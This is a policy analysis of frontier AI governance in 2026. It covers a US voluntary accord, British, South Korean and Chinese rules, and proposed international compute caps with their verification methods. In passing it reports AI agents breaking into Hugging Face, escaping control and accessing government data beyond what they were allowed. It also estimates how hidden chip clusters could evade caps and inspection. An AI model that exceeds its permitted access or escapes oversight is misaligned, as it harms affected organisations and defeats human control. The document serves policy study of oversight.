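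The best argument for this approach is speed. The companies are due to have auditors three months after signing, while even California's disclosure law took a year. The accord is also easy to change, which helps because nobody yet knows how to do the most demanding kinds of audit. Companies have their own reasons to cooperate, since a serious accident would drive away customers and probably lead to a strict law. Jensen Huang of Nvidia made a similar point at the signing when he said that safety is how companies earn trust. His remark is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety rules would make the United States lose the race with China.

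Wheeler's main criticism of the accord, in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), is that it lets the companies decide how much oversight they will have and what it will cover. He had already argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) that AI laboratories need to make decisions in the public interest.

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in supports this criticism. OpenAI invited the investigators, but it also chose the dates, limited the questions and denied them access to the main model. An auditor under the accord may face similar limits, and will also depend on the company for its fee. To address this problem in financial auditing, American law makes it a crime to mislead a public company's auditor and has a separate board inspect the auditors. The accord contains no comparable penalty for misleading an auditor.

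Other laws might still give the promises some force. California's suit against OpenAI claims that the company misled the public about its safety controls. A state could make the same claim against a company that falsely tells its customers it follows the accord. But vague promises are hard to break, so companies have a reason to keep the standards vague.

The accord could work well for companies that already want to be careful. It does much less about a company that finds an audit inconvenient, which is the kind people usually want a law for. No signatory has broken the accord so far, but its first deadline hasn't passed.

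### Which events changed positions

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 strengthened the argument about China just as the new administration was forming its policy. The administration had shown little interest in safety testing, but within two months of Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, it was inviting companies to submit models before release. The timing and the order's emphasis on cybersecurity suggest that Mythos moved policy in the opposite direction from DeepSeek, although CAISI had been working on reviews earlier.

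The July break-in changed the companies' public position more than the president's. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that by mid-September technology executives were calling for regulation, while Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that Trump still opposed regulation and that Congress had no consensus. In September, Nextgov/FCW reported that OpenAI's agents had also accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

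*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the Senate talks. The Senate draft would have overridden the state laws that OpenAI had warned about in 2025, so the company could accept stricter federal duties and still get what it had asked for. Its support is better evidence that it now expects some regulation than that it wants strict regulation.

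Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, signed the accord but called it only "a start". Basu also reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked share prospectus. Companies have legal reasons to disclose serious risks, so the warning doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks such a disaster is, but it does make it harder to dismiss the risk as a belief held only by the industry's critics.

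Preemption proposals have also become narrower. The 2025 proposal would have banned state AI laws for ten years without replacing them. The House draft of June 2026 would override some of them for three years and add federal duties. Opponents haven't persuaded Congress to drop preemption, but its supporters now have to offer more in return.

### Campaign money and the end of the Congress

Both sides tried to influence the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. In August 2025 technology companies and investors pledged up to $200 million to two political groups that favour light regulation, Leading the Future and a group funded by Meta. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more regulation.

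The tenfold advantage for opponents of regulation in these figures is only a rough indication, because it comes from comparing pledges to two groups with a single donation to another. The figures also don't separate industry from its critics, since Anthropic sells frontier models itself. A company in its position may sincerely want stricter rules and also expect to cope with them better than its rivals would.

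Smaller campaigns can be easier to connect to a particular bill. In the week that Trahan published her draft, Americans for Responsible Innovation was running advertisements in her home state of Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. She had already faced strong criticism over preemption. She kept preemption in the draft but limited it to three years and exempted laws on how people use AI. The public record doesn't show whether the criticism led to those limits.

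The News International connected the accord to voters' growing concern about AI before the elections. That concern may have helped bring the companies to the White House, and the agreement came before either side's spending had led to a law. By early December, the industry's groups had not obtained a federal override of state laws, and their opponents had not obtained binding federal duties.

Any current bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, and in September he said only that the committee might hold another, according to Stan. The annual defence bill is still advancing through Congress, but the AI measures that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to it concern chips for China.

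## The United Kingdom, South Korea and China

The British government, like the Trump administration, relies on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily, but it is far more worried about where the technology is heading. South Korea has a law with a compute threshold and has promised not to fine anyone in the law's first year. China examines chatbots before the public can use them, but its guidance on AI escaping human control is voluntary. All three governments have seen the same published tests and incidents, so comparing them helps show how much of their policy comes from their views of the risk.

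### Britain's postponed law

The Labour Party won the general election of July 2024 with a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which set out the new government's legislative plans, repeated the aim but named no bill. Ministers at first expected to publish a draft bill within months, but they put it off in early 2025 as the new American administration turned against AI regulation. By that summer they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright and take at least another year.

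In November 2026 Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI, as MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

After the summer's incidents, ministers had begun to sound more willing to legislate. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. In September, a government spokesperson said that existing laws might not always be enough (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

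The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the measure closest to becoming law. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as hospitals and water companies, extend them to data centres, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October, Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill's rules could also address loss of control and the reporting of near misses (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, an amendment tabled a week later would help the government find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen, but leaves the details to secondary legislation.

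The bill mainly regulates the organisations that AI might attack. If a developer's agents broke into a British hospital, the hospital would have to report the attack within a day. As ministers have described the bill so far, the developer would have no matching duty to report that it had lost control of its agents.

### Testing by permission

Britain relies mainly on its AI Security Institute, which was founded in 2023 and has more than 100 technical specialists. The institute's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives roughly $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

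Developers agree to give the Institute access to their models, often before release. The Institute's staff try to get dangerous help from a model or defeat its safeguards, and they tell the developer what they found. The Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability and later probed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Developers have good reason to cooperate because they get expert testing that they would struggle to buy elsewhere. The Institute can also publish its results, and few outsiders can produce comparable ones.

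The Institute can't make a company hand over a model, disclose an incident or delay a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists these missing powers among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, and points out that nothing obliges a company to act when its safety assessment differs from the Institute's. The committee also wants controls on models that companies use internally and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. It recommends a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

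Even the existing access is insecure. Narayan said ministers had spent several weeks working with the laboratories and the American government to keep it, and that the Institute was now testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Because the Institute depends on goodwill, it also has a reason to be tactful in public, as METR had with OpenAI.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, published a letter to him from the AI Security Institute (2026), dated 29 November. The Institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will work on more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). It also cited signs that AI is already helping to build AI. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI had valued its research agents'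 usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

### The government's reasons for waiting

Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AI capable of building better AI without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", and that the world was at a tipping point. He said AI tools had helped attackers carry out a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wants developers to report incidents quickly and independent experts to check how they manage risks, but he didn't propose a British law requiring either.

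Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He argued that the United States and then China develop the most advanced models first, so no country could solve the problem with its own law. A British law that cut off the country's access to those models would be "counterproductive" (quoted in Faisal, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026). Narayan had said in an October speech that openly distributed models make it impossible for a country to isolate itself (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026).

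The worry about access is reasonable. Britain's economy is about a fifth the size of the European Union's, so a company would lose much less by leaving Britain than by leaving the EU. The American directive against Anthropic's models in June showed how suddenly foreign customers can lose access. But Britain had no frontier law then, so staying unregulated doesn't guarantee access.

Reynolds' argument is also much stronger against some laws than others. A company might well avoid a country that could delay every release for months, but it would have little reason to leave over having to send British officials the incident reports and risk assessments it already prepares for the European Commission. Britain is also less marginal than Reynolds implied, because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, although its parent company is American.

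A legal right to test models would matter most when a company refused to cooperate. It could work with an American company that has British customers, but it would do little about a Chinese open-weight model that anyone in Britain can download.

The government has also put money into defence. Two pilot programmes used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments, and the latest Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI and protecting public services. This spending will help however quickly AI advances, but it does not regulate how developers behave. In *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, Khan (2026) criticised Burnham's guardrails on the grounds that "principles are not laws."

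### South Korea's high threshold

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the European Union's AI Act, it covers both uses and models. Companies must tell people when a product or service uses generative AI, and must label realistic fakes. They have further duties for "high-impact" systems, such as those used in health care, hiring and lending. Foreign companies with large sales or many users in Korea must appoint a representative there.

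The decree under South Korea's AI Basic Act sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers of systems covered by this part of the Act must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the science ministry on what they have done.

The decree sets two conditions besides compute. The system must use the most advanced technology, and its risks must be capable of seriously and widely affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights. Unlike in Europe, crossing the compute threshold alone doesn't trigger the extra duties.

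When the Act took effect, the ministry said that no model in Korea or abroad met the standard. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by then, so the ministry may have thought that those models failed another condition, or it may have lacked figures that their developers don't publish.

Korean models were well below the line. SK Telecom, a leading Korean developer, reported that it trained its A.X K1 model on about 10 trillion tokens. The model uses about 33 billion parameters for each token, so the usual approximation gives

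C ≈ 6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is a fiftieth of the threshold. If Korean developers increased their training compute fivefold a year, as frontier developers have done, they would need about 2.4 years (ln 50 ÷ ln 5) to reach it. That would be mid-2028. Until then the duties could probably apply only to foreign companies, so the threshold costs Korean developers almost nothing.

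The penalties are mild too. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. If a developer neglects the duties that apply above the threshold, the ministry must first order it to comply, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The fine is tiny compared with the cost of a frontier training run, so the order and the publicity around it would matter much more.

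*AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (Shim, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has called the Korean law a useful reference for other countries, and describes a first year focused on guidance instead of punishment. Korean companies complain that they can't tell which systems count as high-impact, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (July 2026). Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, said the Act lacks procedures for deciding who is liable, and for compensating victims, when an AI system causes an accident by acting on its own (Kim, 2026, in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). This problem is more relevant to the Hugging Face break-in than the companies' complaint is.

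The government also wants Korea to have its own frontier models. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, a senior presidential adviser on AI strategy, cited the American restriction on Claude Mythos 5 in June and warned that such controls could return at any time. Ha's answer was to keep building Korean AI and to review whether the national model project can still narrow the gap with the frontier. British ministers responded to the same dependence by deciding to avoid laws that might annoy the suppliers.

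### China's rules for public services

China's binding rules deal mainly with what AI shows the public. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to people in mainland China has had to pass a security assessment and register the service with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

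A technical standard from 2024 shows what the assessment involves. It lists 31 risks, most of which concern content, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination, and violations of privacy or commercial secrets. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones, so a company can't pass by making the model refuse everything. A model that is very good at hacking could still pass these tests.

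Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. Some labels are visible or audible to users, while others are hidden in the file's metadata and identify the provider. Social media platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users when content appears to come from AI.

None of these rules contains a compute threshold, and their duties depend instead on a service's audience and influence. For instance, draft rules for companion chatbots in December 2025 proposed a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the mainland public, so they would not have covered an internal test like OpenAI's.

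### Loss of control in Chinese guidance

Chinese official documents discuss catastrophic risks. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and also covered the risk of AI helping with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for developers, with "red lines" that models must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. These lines resemble the capability thresholds of American companies.

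Both frameworks are voluntary. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a general AI law in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans but dropped it from the 2025 plan. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure and to improve risk monitoring, but it sets no specific duties for frontier developers.

The warnings could lead to binding rules, although a sceptic could say that they help China's diplomacy and require nothing of it. Voluntary guidance in China sometimes becomes law quite quickly. The labelling rules, for example, began as a practice guide in August 2023 and were compulsory two years later. If the government decided that loss of control was urgent, it would already have definitions and draft tests to work from.

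China's shortage of chips makes a compute threshold less attractive there. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2, its leading model of July 2025, used 32 billion parameters for each of 15.5 trillion training tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. South Korea's threshold is more than 30 times higher, and the European one over three times higher. China would need a much lower threshold to cover such a model, and that would burden companies that American export controls already keep short of computing power. The state can restrain developers without a threshold, through its influence over who may import chips and who may use public computing centres.

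The Chinese government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 promotes rapid adoption, with targets of more than 70% uptake of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Chinese companies are short of chips, which gives them a reason to publish their models' parameters, because foreign users can then run the models on their own computing power. China's registration rules do little about copies run abroad, since the rules concern services to the public in mainland China. British MPs worry about these models becoming embedded in the UK economy.

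### Timing and a country's place in the industry

| | Government's view of when severe harm may come | Binding rules for developers | Place in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Soon: the prime minister sees a tipping point now | None specific to frontier models | Strong in testing; depends largely on American models |
| South Korea | No official date; the law allows time to adapt | Safety duties above 10²⁶ FLOP, with fines suspended at first | Trying to build its own frontier models |
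| China | Loss of control is mainly a future risk | Registration, content tests and labels for public services | Close behind the United States but short of chips |

China's policy of binding rules for present harms and guidance for future ones fits its published view of timing fairly well, but that view may not have produced the policy. Beijing was already registering recommendation algorithms in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and would probably control what chatbots tell people whatever it believed about superintelligence. Its targets for the use of agents, however, would be hard to defend if it expected to lose control of the agents within two or three years.

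South Korea's lenient first year would make sense if severe harms were some way off, but it also suits a government trying to build an industry, so it is weak evidence of what officials expect. Their later decisions should be better evidence. If a Korean model approaches 10²⁶ FLOP and the government raises the threshold without new evidence about risk, it would more likely be doing so to help the industry.

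Britain is the clearest case of a government whose policy doesn't match its view of when harm will come. Burnham expects severe harm sooner than the other two governments appear to, yet Britain has the fewest binding rules. He hopes to sign the Manchester Compact at a summit in November 2027, by which time the AI Futures Project thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably exist. In September, ministers were exploring a power to restrict dangerous systems, which would fit his warning better. Parliament could grant it in advance, and companies would have little reason to withhold their models over a power the government might never use.

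## Proposals for an international limit on training compute

Some researchers and campaigners want governments to go much further than Britain's proposed Manchester Compact. They want a ban on training models with more than a set amount of compute until developers can show that such training is safe. Most of them fear superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at all intellectual work, and think nobody yet knows how to control it.

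### The published caps

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, who include a member of the campaign group PauseAI, designed a "Compute Pause Button", meaning the laws and equipment that governments would need to halt large training runs. Two other caps come from *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. *How to Catch a GPU* lists these limits:

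| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Approval or licence above | Clusters forbidden above | Clusters needing oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | No limit | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) |
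| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) |

The lowest and highest caps would have very different effects. A cap of 10²⁴ would forbid repeating the training of DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, while a cap of 10²⁷ would leave most or all of today's models legal. At recent rates of growth, the largest runs will reach 10²⁷ around mid-2027.

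Limits on a cluster's speed can matter more than the cap on total compute. Running nonstop at full speed, the largest cluster allowed under Miotti and colleagues' proposal would take more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, while the largest allowed under Aguirre's would take less than four months.

Public support is broader for slowing AI down than for any of these proposed limits. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (quoted in josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*).

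Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. But Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that each company could slow down by itself at any time, and that the companies' proposals depend on rivals doing the same and partly on government regulation. Competition, profit and Trump's opposition are all obstacles to a slowdown.

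### Why supporters would stop training before any test

The European Union uses training compute to decide which models need testing. MIRI's proposed treaty would instead prohibit training runs above a compute limit, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and testing it afterwards may be too late.

A dangerous model is much harder to control once it exists. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the best open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and a country has no known way to prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy.

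Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million will find the treaty's burdens out of all proportion to the risk, even with better inspection methods.

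Under the treaty, a developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code and data for review, use only approved training methods, and wait for written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but further training of any existing model could not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better methods would keep improving AI even under a very low cap on training compute. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances general AI capabilities, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea.

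Governments would check the research ban by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. This is easier while only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) must also account for the likely automation of AI research, because an AI system can't be interviewed the way a researcher can.

### What a small or hidden cluster could do

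Scher and colleagues would register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and achieve half their peak speed. An H100's peak in that format is about 1,979 trillion operations per second, so its effective speed is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴. For 16 chips, the time to reach the cap is

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

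or two years. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, it would be five years. An unregistered cluster could therefore break the cap, but only very slowly.

The table estimates what larger hidden sites could do, assuming the same effective speed. Its last column uses the findings of *How to Catch a GPU* on sites whose owners do not try to conceal them.

| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Chance of finding the site |
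|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years | Poor: it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Low: its cooling looks like a hospital's or hotel's |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years | Good: satellites can see its cooling equipment |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 117 days | Very good: hard to hide even deliberately |

A cap of 10²⁷ would be far easier to enforce, because only a huge site could break it in a useful time. Inspectors might never find a site of 1,000 chips, which could break the lower cap in under two weeks.

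A model trained with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP would probably be weaker than many that people already use. The same site would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶, the scale of today's largest runs. The low cap can therefore work despite some undetected cheating, but it also forbids a lot of training that is probably harmless.

### Which checks exist today

An inspectorate would have to monitor the chips it knows about, track new ones from the factory, and find any that are hidden. MIRI's proposed treaty would give countries 120 days to register their clusters and move them into declared sites. Countries would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

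*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates how ready the main methods are:

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Which chips are in a building | Usable now, but needs many inspectors |
| Electricity monitoring | Whether a site uses a lot of power | Usable now; can't tell AI from other heavy computing |
| Software that recognises training | What kind of work chips are doing | 95% accurate in tests; unproven against deliberate disguise |
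| Chip register | Who holds each chip | Needs engineering, but no new science |
| Timing of signals to known servers | Roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering; under $1 million over several years |
| Tamper-resistant counters on chips | How much computation a chip has done | Needs research |
| Cryptographic proof of training | How a developer trained a model | Needs research |
| Off-switches in chips | Nothing, but they can stop forbidden use | Needs research |

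Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that record their operations, but engineers built these to find faults, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them. Chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure counters, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Until then, a treaty would depend on physical inspections and on countries switching off any chips they wouldn't let inspectors monitor.

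New chips are the easiest to track because few factories can make them, while hidden chips are the hardest. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, but *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that around a million might remain untraced. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total, although intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

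### The closing window

Barnett, who also helped to write MIRI's treaty, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. Smuggling and ordinary sales spread chips to more places. Better methods reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model, and new techniques let developers split a training run between distant sites. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. Restraint also becomes less popular as economies come to depend on AI.

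Some of these changes are easier to undo than others. A government can start to allow inspections after years of refusing them, but Barnett rates better training methods and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

The smallest site that satellites reliably spot has about 10,000 H100s. If a dangerous model would take that many chips to train today, and training efficiency improves threefold a year, the same run would need 1,000 chips in about two years and 100 in about four. Barnett cites estimates of up to sixtyfold a year, at which the number of chips needed would fall tenfold every seven months. Secure counters would probably come too late to help, because they would not be in wide use for at least five and a half years. By then, at threefold a year, the run would need only about 24 chips.

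Even someone who expects no serious harm before 2040 has a reason to oppose delaying a limit on training compute. By then, the only way to stop a dangerous training run might be to monitor privately owned computers, which Scher and colleagues themselves consider morally undesirable.

The opposing argument is that waiting brings better knowledge, and events in 2026 support it to some extent. Governments learned how little mid-2025 models helped novices in a laboratory, and how OpenAI's agents behaved when they escaped. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP imposed at the end of 2025 would have banned training 2026's frontier models, none of which has caused a catastrophe. Waiting could also improve enforcement by allowing time to develop tamper-resistant counters and better location checks, which don't exist yet.

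But the knowledge governments gain may not include what they need. Nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be the first that is too dangerous to create, and governments might recognise either point only after passing it.

Barnett recommends that governments immediately locate existing chips, build location checks into new ones, pay for research on monitoring, require companies to report what their models can do, and exchange information with China. The immediate recommendations don't include a halt. Someone who wants to wait for better evidence can accept all of them, because they keep a later cap possible and cost little if one is never needed. The closing window for a cap is therefore a good argument for preparing to impose one, but it justifies imposing one now only for people who already believe that the danger is severe and close.

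Barnett also wants export controls to keep chipmaking in a few countries. If the controls instead speed up China's own chipmaking, as their critics argue, new chips will become harder to track.

### Whether rivals would cheat

Supporters agree that neither the United States nor China would trust the other to obey a cap. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The START treaties are a partial precedent, because Washington and Moscow let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep suspicion. But missiles are easier to count than computations, and the United States or China might refuse to open a military data centre that contains AI chips to inspectors.

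*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause as a game between a leading country and a follower. The follower progresses partly by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes, so a paused leader stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead would suggest. Cooperation can continue while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither country more than it gains from the agreement.

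However, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so each month a secret project could catch up with the frozen frontier faster, leaving the other country less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation is possible only through month 18.9. That number depends on the example's assumptions, but the problem is serious for MIRI's treaty, which might have to last for decades and would let monitored chip production continue.

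Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States should use the threat of throttling to obtain limits on both countries. A common cap would address China's objection, but Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its technological lead under it.

The United States and China are nowhere near such a bargain. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Days later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). In November he and Xi Jinping agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump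 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how this would work.

### The power to enforce and the benefits lost

Under MIRI's proposed treaty, the United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, and each could veto any decision. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and could face sanctions. If these measures failed, members could take stronger action to disrupt an AI project, and Barnett accepts that this might mean military force in extreme cases. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly sign a treaty alongside China, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections without signing, as it does for nuclear material.

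Supporters of a limit reply that having no limit would concentrate power even more, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is a few years away, but if it is 30 years away, the world would have created a powerful inspectorate to prevent something that companies could not yet build. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone can disable a chip would reduce the risk of abuse, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

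The lost benefits also depend on timing. People would keep today's models, and the inspectorate could exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, but society would lose whatever better general models might have contributed to medicine and science. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because a society can recover from slow progress but not from extinction. That reasoning can justify a halt of almost any length, so it matters whether the halt has a believable end.

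### How a cap could end

Finke examined earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None set out conditions for ending the agreement once it had succeeded. Their exit terms mostly cover countries that want to leave early.

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the cap once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of AI control and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. A panel of experts could judge this, but governments might resent its power, and companies would have billions of dollars at stake in its decision. A fixed end date would avoid these problems, but companies could stockpile chips and prepare enormous training runs for that day.

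Finke recommends a compromise, with a fixed initial period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre so far.

Lifting the cap all at once would be dangerous if training methods had kept improving. After five years of threefold annual gains in efficiency, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model that takes more than 10²⁸ FLOP to train with today's methods. Developers would skip several generations of models that nobody had been able to test. Finke therefore envisages raising the limit in steps, so that inspectors have time to study each generation before allowing the next.
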